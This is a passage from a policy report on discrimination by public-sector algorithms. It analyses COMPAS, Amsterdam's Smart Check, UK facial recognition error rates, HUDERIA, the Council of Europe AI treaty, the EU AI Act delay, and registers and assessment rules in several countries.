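A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program finds the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, solely because the groups reoffend at different rates. Putting the Broward figures into the formula gives the false positive rates ProPublica reported, 45% and 23%.

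Equalising the error rates makes the flags less reliable for one group than for the other. If the program wrongly flagged 40% of innocent people in both groups and still caught 60% of reoffenders, it would make 120 correct and 320 wrong flags in the second group. Only 27% of that group's flags would be right, compared with 60% in the first. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no score can meet fairness requirements of this kind together unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

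The proof does not show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates of 51% and 39% count new charges, which partly depend on whom the police watch, so the true gap in reoffending may be smaller. The economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders in its sample who should have been excluded, which overstated how many people reoffended. The mistake hardly affected the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

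### Which measure discrimination law implies

The *D.H.* test starts by comparing the share of each group that suffers the disadvantage. This is a simpler measure than the false positive rate, which no treaty mentions. COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap that would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof. American regulators have long used a similar rule of thumb for hiring, that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

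The other measures matter at the stage of justification. Northpointe's figure supports a defence, since a flag that is much less reliable for one group would be hard to justify. But wrong flags harm innocent people, and the false positive rate measures how that harm is distributed. The false positive rate should therefore carry the most weight where a flag can cause someone to lose their liberty or income. Where a flag brings help, as in Obermeyer's hospitals, the harm falls on the people the program misses, so the true positive rate matters more.

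Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) estimated from the Broward data that equalising false positive rates, while detaining the same number of people, would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and that about 14% of the people detained would be low-risk.

It would also mean holding Black and white defendants to different thresholds, which looks like direct discrimination. European law leaves some room for this, since *D.H.* repeats that Article 14 allows states to treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities", and that failing to do so can sometimes be a breach. But a court would probably demand strong reasons for a separate threshold for each race. Looking for a better model is less contentious. If two programs predict equally well and one burdens a minority less, an agency that keeps the other will struggle to show that its choice is necessary.

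### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid discrimination when it built Smart Check, a program meant to decide which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The program used 15 characteristics, and the city left out nationality, gender and obvious proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, hired outside reviewers and consulted a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported this in June 2025, after the city gave them access to its model and data.

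The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, was still more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. The city had decided that wrongful investigations should fall evenly on all groups, so its analysts reweighted the training data until the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023 they tried the program on about 1,600 real applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. It also selected more people for investigation than the city had hoped and was no better than the staff at finding wrongful claims. The city ended the project.

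One explanation is that the training data covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, and they differed from real applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the true false positive rate in a group of 100 honest applicants is 10%, a trial will often show anything from 4% to 16%. A city can therefore create a real gap by correcting one that was partly due to chance.

The evidence supports the conclusion that a fair result on old data does not guarantee a fair result in use. Amsterdam found this out by running a trial and measuring the results, whereas the Dutch tax authority used its nationality indicator for years without a comparable check. The evidence does not support the broader conclusion, drawn by some critics, that cities should not try to predict welfare fraud at all.

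### Face recognition by race

In 2020 the judges in *Bridges* criticised South Wales Police for never having checked whether its software was biased. The British authorities have since run such tests. In December 2025 the Home Office published one by the National Physical Laboratory of the program that police use to compare a suspect's picture with the photographs in their national database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so every match was wrong. At the setting the police were using, the share of searches that produced a false match was:

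| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
| --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

When the program searched for a Black woman who was not in the database, it suggested somebody else about one time in ten. An average for all Black people would have hidden that these errors mostly affected women.

A higher threshold reduces such errors, and police leaders ordered one after learning of the bias in 2024. They reversed the decision when forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost leads would have been right, so the forces had a real interest in keeping them. But the people harmed by the lower threshold were overwhelmingly Black and Asian, and nobody consulted them. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement program, which showed no statistically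 significant bias in testing.

Results for live cameras are better. The laboratory's 2023 test of the software used in London and South Wales found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, though lowering the threshold increased false matches of Black people. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove bias in the software, particularly as the police choose where to put the cameras, but they are enough to justify publishing the figures every year.

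### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law calls indirect discrimination "disparate impact". In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for jobs that employees without them were doing well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without proof of intent to discriminate, because the company could not show that they were related to the work. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991.

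On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. The federal employment regulator then closed its pending disparate impact cases. In November the consumer finance regulator proposed dropping the rule for lending, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact regulations for organisations it funds. The housing department proposed a similar repeal in January 2026.

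The administration argues that the rule treats any statistical gap as discrimination and so pushes employers to protect themselves with race-based hiring, which is illegal. The argument has some force. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion, and the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against those who had passed. A company that fears a lawsuit over its software may likewise adjust scores by race without checking whether the original scores were accurate.

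Defenders reply that a gap is only the start of a case. An employer still wins if the requirement serves a real business need and the claimant cannot identify a less discriminatory alternative. Software strengthens the defenders' argument, because a company can test several versions of a model before using one, and because a model has no intentions for a court to uncover. The DUO profile would be lawful under a rule that banned only intentional discrimination.

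The Justice Department's repeal probably matters most for the systems that courts and police use, because many of them receive its grants. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private people could not sue under those regulations, so only the government could enforce them. Someone who shows that a police program wrongly flags Black residents twice as often must now generally prove that the police intended the disparity.

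Employment is different because Congress would have to change the statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs claims that the software company's screening tools reject older applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the case on a disparate impact theory.

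## What states have been urged to do

While the American government has been dropping its rules on unintended discrimination, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have been urging states to strengthen protection. Few of their requests are binding yet. The most detailed is the recommendation on algorithmic systems that the Council of Europe's ministers adopted in April 2020. Its guidelines cover a system from before its purchase until after an appeal.

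### The 2020 recommendation over a system's life

The Council of Europe's ministers asked states to carry out a human rights impact assessment before they buy a system, and to repeat it during development and use. They said independent experts should review the assessment if the system is high-risk, and the public should be able to read any assessment that a state makes or commissions. The ministers also wanted affected people to take part, in some cases with real power over the decision. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had no such power. It opposed Smart Check, but the city built the program anyway.

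The ministers also called for public debate about which areas of public services "may not be determined, decided or optimised through algorithmic systems". They did not name any, so each country has to decide for itself.

Once a system is running, the authority should test it regularly for errors, discriminatory effects and security gaps. In high-risk uses, it should also compare the system with alternatives, for example by running the old procedure alongside it. If a test shows that the system significantly restricts rights, the authority should fix the problem immediately or suspend the system. Following this advice would have kept DUO from relying for years on untested risk points.

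People should be told at first contact that an algorithm is involved. This applies even when a program only helps an official decide, so it goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority should also explain clearly and in good time how the system works and how it reached its result. Trade secrets should not prevent this explanation or an impact assessment. The ministers wanted as much transparency as possible, in proportion to the harm a system could do, but did not demand full disclosure in every case. The secret formula in *Loomis* probably could not meet that standard, since the defendant faced years in prison.

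After a decision, the person should have a chance to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Nobody can waive this right, so a company could not remove it with a tick-box in its terms of service. Independent bodies should monitor how often people challenge each system, publish the figures and make sure the authority corrects the system as well as the individual case. The department that ran Robodebt corrected only the cases it lost, not the system.

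The ministers urged public authorities not to use a system if an assessment finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. An authority already using one should stop, at least until it has reduced the risk. The ministers asked less of companies, which should suspend the activities in question "where appropriate".

None of these recommendations is legally binding. A court cannot strike down a city's fraud program just because the city skipped the impact assessment the ministers recommended. Governments only promised one another to review their laws and report on progress.

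### HUDERIA applied to a school-placement program

The ministers also asked states to develop methods for these assessments. In November 2024 the Council of Europe's intergovernmental Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted one called HUDERIA, a risk and impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes its four elements, which a school-placement program can illustrate.

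Suppose the invented city wants a program to recommend a type of secondary school for each of the 4,000 children who leave its primary schools every year. The program would learn from earlier pupils' marks, absences and addresses, and from how those pupils did later. About 1,000 of the children belong to an ethnic minority.

The city begins with a context-based risk analysis. Its staff write down what the program is for, what data it uses, whom it affects and how much say teachers keep. They then look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely but don't necessarily cause it. Some come from the setting, since a bad recommendation in education can change someone's life. Others come from the design, such as training data that reflect where earlier pupils were allowed to study. Others come from how the program is used, such as whether head teachers know when to overrule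 it.

Next, the staff list the possible harms and rate each on four variables: scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. HUDERIA leaves it to the city to decide how to combine the ratings, and the choice matters. In this example, 4 is the worst rating on each variable:

| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversing | Probability | Sum | Product |
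| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few disabled children go to a school that cannot teach them | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Many children go to a suitable school far from home | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 36 |

The two harms are equally urgent if the city adds the ratings, but the long journeys look more than twice as urgent as the lost education if it multiplies them. The Council of Europe suggests that a formula for human rights may take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, which is a reason not to rely on multiplying alone.

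The analysis ends with a triage, in which the city decides whether to go ahead with the program and how much further work it needs. HUDERIA provides "zero questions" for this. One is whether existing methods, here the teachers' advice, would solve the problem better. Others concern the quality of the data, the fairness of the effects across groups and the risk of misuse.

If the city continues, it consults the people affected, starting with those who face the greatest risk and have the least influence. It might hold evening meetings with interpreters, because an online form would miss some parents. The officials also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, a team of university graduates may not understand why a family prefers a vocational school.

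The third element is a closer assessment of how each harm could happen. Parents might point out that minority children miss school on religious holidays, so a program that counts absences would rate them as weaker pupils. The staff would then raise their estimate of how likely this harm is. They would also consider cumulative effects, such as whether using addresses would deepen the separation that housing already causes.

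Finally, the city draws up a mitigation plan. The city should avoid harm where possible, reduce the harm it can't avoid, and repair or compensate for any that remains. It could avoid some of the harm by dropping absences and addresses from the data. It could reduce the rest by letting the program recommend a more academic school than the teacher did, but never a less academic one. A wrongly placed child could transfer and get extra lessons, and the city could pay for tutoring if it was too late to transfer. The city repeats the process whenever the program, the exams or the population changes.

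HUDERIA is easier to follow than the 2020 recommendation partly because it requires less. It is voluntary, and users may apply only parts of it. They may skip the consultation, and no independent expert has to review the result. Two non-profit organisations, ECNL and Data Society, commented on an earlier proposal and warned that the method could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". That risk remains, because a city that badly wants its program can give it good ratings. Publishing the ratings would help, since parents could then ask why the city thought a harm was unlikely.

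The guidance is also unfinished. The Council of Europe has published detailed lists of risk factors for the analysis, but it left a new committee, CDNET, to write the consultation tools in 2026. CDNET has also been responsible for the Council's AI treaty since January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

### The Framework Convention on AI

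The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It is meant to keep AI systems in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As a framework convention, it sets general aims and leaves each state to choose how to achieve them, but unlike the recommendation, it will bind the states that ratify it.

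The treaty covers fewer systems than the recommendation does. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its explanatory report contrasts such systems with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Spain's BOSCO program would probably fall outside the treaty.

Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies, but only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them. Its supporting duties are more specific. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. People must receive enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed", and must be able to complain to a competent authority. These duties would have helped the Dutch parents whose applications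 were selected for checks because of a hidden score.

Under Article 16 of the treaty, states must adopt measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights throughout a system's life. They must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one. Each state must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. No court hears individual complaints under the treaty.

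Earlier drafts of the treaty were stricter. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions and found that the first ones gave people a right to see records and a right to human review. The drafters removed both rights in July 2023, along with rules that applied directly to companies. The states negotiated in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell who wanted these changes. Some civil society groups blamed the involvement of the United States and other non-members. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because it requires AI to be consistent with human rights law and its principles can help courts develop that law.

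States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is entirely outside it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption". The clause is broad enough that an intelligence service could score people without any of the risk assessments a welfare office would need. But the treaty still requires these activities to respect international human rights law. The Strasbourg Court could therefore still review a case like that of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, whom Turkey convicted using data from its intelligence service.

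The treaty lets states either apply its principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Norway chose to apply them, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. Stoyanova notes that, under the explanatory report, voluntary measures can count as appropriate, so a government might satisfy the duty partly with a code of conduct. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software could have much better protection in one country than in another, even if both had joined the treaty.

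By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They were 15 Council of Europe members, five other states (including the United States, Canada and Japan) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The treaty was therefore not in force. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The EU is not a Council member, so the earliest possible date was February 2027. Some websites give an earlier date. For example, a 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the treaty would take effect that November after ratifications by countries including Britain,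 France and Norway. Britain and Norway had only signed it, and France had not signed separately from the EU. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the official list of signatures and ratifications.

### The calls from the United Nations

UN bodies have focused more on whether governments should use certain systems at all. In October 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, reported to the General Assembly on what he called the digital welfare state. He warned that governments were using technology to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish" and moving towards a "digital welfare dystopia".

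Alston objected to the purpose of many systems as well as their errors. Governments presented them as improvements to public services but often used them to cut spending and look for fraud. He wanted states to ask instead how technology could raise the living standards of poor people, and to regulate technology companies by law because voluntary ethics codes were not enough. He also opposed making services available only online, since many people who need them lack a computer or the skills to use one. He made similar points in written arguments to the Hague court considering SyRI.

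A program that compares income records with benefit files can find people who receive too little as well as people who receive too much. Using it to find people who receive too little would also reduce the harm that errors do, because a family wrongly flagged as missing out on a benefit gets an unnecessary letter, while a family wrongly flagged as cheating may lose its income.

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. For other systems that pose a serious risk, she urged a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards were in place. She also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public places, at least until the authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or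 discrimination.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States proposed and more than 120 states co-sponsored. The Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution is not binding, excludes military uses and does not name any systems that states should stop using. A government can therefore support it without ending any of its programs. Later that year Ashwini K.P., the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, asked states to consider prohibiting systems with unacceptable risks, including those that foster racial discrimination.

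More recent UN decisions have concerned research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is due in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel may summarise evidence for governments but may not prescribe policy or rule on complaints.

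### Bans or safeguards

Supporters of bans argue that safeguards tend to weaken after a government has bought a system. Baden-Württemberg's late approval of Palantir's software fits this argument. Unlike a ban, human review depends on the diligence of thousands of officials, and it may provide little protection, as the Spanish police's acceptance of 95% of risk scores suggests.

Supporters of safeguards reply that a ban also stops useful systems, sometimes before anyone knows they are useful. A ban on scoring families would have prevented the American trial in which fewer children went to hospital with injuries when social workers could see a risk score.

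A moratorium is a compromise that requires an authority to justify a system before using it. But some of the evidence can come only from use. Laboratory tests can measure how often face recognition software confuses two people, but only a trial on real cases can show whether officers notice its mistakes. A moratorium that allowed small, supervised trials with published results would solve this problem, although the people in the trials would still bear the risks.

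The right remedy depends largely on whether the harm comes from errors or from the system working as intended. Better data, testing and appeals can reduce wrongful fraud accusations, so safeguards make sense for benefit systems. They do much less to protect a protester whom the police want to identify, because a more accurate camera makes identification easier. Bans are easier to justify for such uses and for penalties based on a person's predicted beliefs.

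### Soft rules or binding ones

The Council of Europe's texts illustrate a trade-off between detail and legal force:

| | 2020 recommendation | HUDERIA | Framework Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | None | None | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| Systems covered | All algorithmic systems | AI systems | AI systems that infer their outputs |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory if high-risk, with independent review | A method that users may adapt | Duty to manage risks, with no set method |
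| Human decision on request | Yes, and nobody can waive it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Risks that nobody can reduce | Public authorities should not use the system | The user decides | States must consider a ban |

Stoyanova recounts that in 2020 a body of government-appointed experts gave three reasons for preferring a general treaty: detailed duties might be premature, more states would join, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. The first reason is now weaker because courts and regulators have since examined many systems and found similar faults. Wide membership has not yet followed, since no state had ratified the treaty two years after it opened for signature.

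Non-binding texts can still influence judges. The Strasbourg Court often consults them when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and in *Glukhin* it cited the Council of Europe's guidelines on facial recognition. But this happens only after someone has brought a case, often years after the harm. A welfare office choosing a supplier risks little by ignoring a recommendation. A binding duty to assess a system before choosing it would probably change more decisions, and states could create that duty in national law without waiting for the treaty.

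### Whether individual rights can address harm to groups

Even binding rights may miss some harm, because they usually depend on one person who knows about a violation and can prove it. Karen Yeung, a law professor who wrote a 2019 Council of Europe study on responsibility for digital technologies, doubted that this approach could deal with harm spread across many people. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha extended the argument to harm that affects society as a whole, such as damage to elections or the rule of law. A chatbot that changed one vote in a hundred could change the result of a close election without wronging any voter in a way that a court would recognise.

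Proof is difficult in the school-placement example. Suppose 40% of the city's children used to get a place at an academic school. The program reduces this to 36% for the 1,000 minority children and leaves it at about 40% for the others. The number of minority children who miss out each year rises from 600 to 640, but nobody can tell which 40 lost a place because of the program. Each of the 640 can show only a 6% chance (40 in 640) that the program was the reason, which is far too low to win an ordinary claim for damages.

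Defenders of human rights law can answer that courts have already adapted. In *D.H.*, the Roma children won with statistical evidence, without proving what would have happened to each of them. Campaign groups brought the case against SyRI. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Strasbourg Court let an association sue over climate policy without showing that any member was personally a victim, although it rejected the claims of four individual women.

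These answers help only partly. The gap in Ostrava was 28-fold, while minority children in the invented city get academic places at about nine-tenths of the rate of other children. That difference would pass the American four-fifths rule of thumb, and a European court might also find it too small to require justification. The Court also based the association's right to sue on the special features of climate change, so a group challenging an algorithm cannot count on the same treatment.

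Smuha drew on environmental law because pollution, like AI, does small amounts of harm to many people. She proposed mandatory impact assessments with public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to courts for people who cannot show personal harm. The Council of Europe's ministers had asked for some of these measures in 2020, including independent review and ways for groups as well as individuals to contest a system.

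Such measures would work alongside individual rights. An auditor who finds the 4-point gap can make the city correct the program, which no single family could do. But a program that treats both groups equally on average can still send a child to the wrong school because a clerk mixed up two files, and that child needs her own hearing.

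## What states have done, and whether it works

European Union governments have put more into binding law than the other governments urged to act. Their AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses and does not regulate most other software. Its definition of AI is close to the one in the Council of Europe's treaty, so the Act probably also excludes programs like Robodebt, whose rules people wrote by hand.

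### The bans

Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age, disability or poverty, where this is likely to cause significant harm. They may not score people's behaviour and use the score to treat them badly in an unrelated part of life. They may not predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person, or build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to guess a person's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation. Police may not use live facial recognition, apart from the exceptions that allowed Italy to start using it.

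Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Breaking a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 changes.

The bans are narrower than they sound. A border force may still use emotion recognition on travellers, because that ban covers only workplaces and schools. Police may still predict where crimes will happen. The ban on guessing beliefs covers only guesses made from biometric data. It would not stop the invented city's module, which guesses claimants' politics from their social media posts, but data protection law might.

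### Who must do what for a high-risk system

The high-risk list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A school-placement program, a tool that ranks job applicants and a score that predicts reoffending would normally be covered.

The company that develops a system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. These staff should be able to recognise automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The Act does not require either organisation to measure how often staff catch errors, the evidence Green wanted before any agency relies on human review.

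A developer can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares a file for a human decision. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final amendment kept a shorter version.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses a high-risk system. It binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it affects, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how they will handle complaints, and then notify the national supervisor of the results. Most private employers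 are exempt, although the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The article does not require anyone to consult the people affected, get an outside review or abandon a system that does badly. The Council of Europe's ministers had asked for all three in 2020, at least for public authorities.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation to anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed system's output. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a person made with the help of a score, which Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not. *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation that took the decision owes the explanation, not the developer. An employer can therefore explain only as much as the developer has told it. The right does not include a new decision or a human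 review.

| | Who must act | What it leaves out | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans | Everyone | Many neighbouring uses | February 2025; two since December 2026 |
| Human oversight | Developer and user | Any test of whether reviewers catch errors | December 2027 |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, providers of public services, credit scorers, life and health insurers | Most private employers; outside review | December 2027 |
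| Explanation (Article 86) | The organisation that took the decision | A new decision | August 2026 on paper |

### The delay to December 2027

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, has until August 2028. The list did not change, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

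The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time. The technical standards explaining how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the companies. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines, according to Rijo. Fixed deadlines are safer for the people these systems score, because a date that depends on the standards can be postponed repeatedly.

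The argument about standards has some force for developers, who would otherwise have to guess how much testing for bias is enough. It is much weaker for Article 27, because a city does not need a technical standard to write down whom its fraud program could harm. The city does need information from the developer, whose duty to supply it also started later, but it can ask for that information in its contract.

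Critics see the changes as deregulation presented as simplification. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions asked the Commission not to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR. They had good reason to worry about systems already in use, because the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble to the amendment, later copies of the same model are exempt too.

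Suppose that in November 2027 a company launches a program that ranks job applicants. It can keep selling the program to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it redesigns the program to remove a bias against older applicants, it may have to meet all the requirements. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify for it.

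Public authorities' systems are exempt only temporarily. Their developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, a date already in the original Act. A benefits office that bought a fraud model in 2024 could still use it for six years before any of these duties applied.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August, because the amendment postponed only the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the duties for them. But a job applicant rejected today probably cannot rely on that right, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, and the exemption for existing systems covers everything in the Act except the bans.

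### What applies now

The Act also has transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026). Organisations must generally tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. A traveller at a border may not be told, because systems that the law permits for detecting crime are exempt. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but the amendment requires only that they take measures to support that understanding. This matters most for the people meant to overrule the software.

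The amendment changed impact assessments only slightly. An organisation may now refer to the data protection assessment it must already do under the GDPR, or copy parts of it, instead of writing everything again. This saves effort when the first assessment is good, but copying an inadequate one, such as South Wales Police's, would repeat its mistakes.

The Act had let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to check for bias. The amendment extends this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use such data only if nothing less sensitive would work, and they must protect it strictly, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules already apply.

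With this exception, a benefits office could make the kind of comparison DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, never made. But the exception does not require the comparison, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses. An office that suspects its program treats minorities unfairly may prefer not to find out, because the result could end up in court. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias.

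Under the original Act, equality bodies and data protection authorities could demand a system's documentation directly. The amendment requires them to go through the market supervisor, which must pass on what they need. They keep any powers they have under other laws.

### Canada, Australia and California

Canada's rules are older and cover more kinds of software. Since April 2020 federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a program to make an administrative decision or help an official make one. Simple rule-based programs count, so a Canadian system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment. Officials answer a long questionnaire, and their answers produce a percentage score that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Departments must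 publish the results of the assessment.

A department fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers about safeguards can lower its system's level. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the impact score is cut by 15%. A system that scores 54% is at level III, which starts above 50%. The discount lowers its score to about 46%, which is level II, and the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but this discount can remove the requirement for a human decision, which is the most important safeguard.

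Australia's public inquiry into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but agencies now mostly follow policy rather than law. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* describes how the financial regulator responded when the central AI policy changed in December 2025. By March 2026 the regulator had added an internal register of its AI uses with a named owner for each, impact assessments, and reports of high-risk uses to the government's digital agency. These steps make someone inside the agency responsible, but the register is internal, so claimants learn nothing from it.

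From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or help to make. The rule covers any computer program, so it avoids the gap in the European definition. But few people read privacy policies, and the law does not give those affected a right to contest the decisions.

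California's main rules bind businesses but not the state's own agencies. From 1 January 2027, a company that uses software to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care must tell people beforehand and explain the result on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as offering an appeal to a human. The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The regulator dropped an earlier draft that covered tools that merely help a person decide, so a company can avoid the rules, as it can avoid Article 22, by using a reviewer who has real authority.

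Californian companies must also assess the risks of such systems. An earlier draft of the rules would have forbidden them to use a system if its risks to privacy outweighed its benefits. In the final version, avoiding such use is only the goal of the assessment.

### What public registers show

The Dutch state has listed its algorithms in a public register since 2022. In September 2025 the interior ministry told parliament that the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 that January (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Departments had promised to add their high-risk systems by the end of the year. The minister responsible did not think the time was right for a legal duty to register, but had asked the government's internal auditors to check whether the entries were good and complete.

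In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, surveyed the AI that central government used. Organisations rated 30 of their systems as high-risk, but the auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to avoid that label because it brings strict requirements. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems surveyed. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, later pressed the government over the finding that only 5% of systems were in the register.

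The tax authority's case shows how much the "high-risk" label matters. In 2025 the authority reported that it had no high-risk AI systems but had 84 other algorithms significant enough to register, and that it had dealt with 39 of them. The benefits office at the centre of the childcare scandal, now a separate body, did not plan to finish its register entries until 2026.

Since 2024, a government policy, not a statute, has required British central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 by January 2025. The policy exempts some tools, so the small number does not prove that departments broke it, but it is hard to reconcile with how widely they say they use AI. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, calls public-sector AI "opaque" and "unaccountable", according to Telecompaper's *ORG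 warns of "unaccountable" public sector AI deployment in UK*.

California's agencies must report their high-risk automated systems to the state every year. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before (Johnson 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). An agency that classifies its own systems can misclassify them in good faith, because its staff may not think of an old scoring formula as AI.

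Since July 2023, private employers in New York City that screen applicants with automated tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit. The others may have broken the law or decided that their tool did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and nobody outside the companies could tell which. In December 2025 the state's auditors reported finding at least 17 apparent breaches at 32 companies where the city's own review had found one.

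| Scheme | What organisations or enforcers reported | What others found |
| --- | --- | --- |
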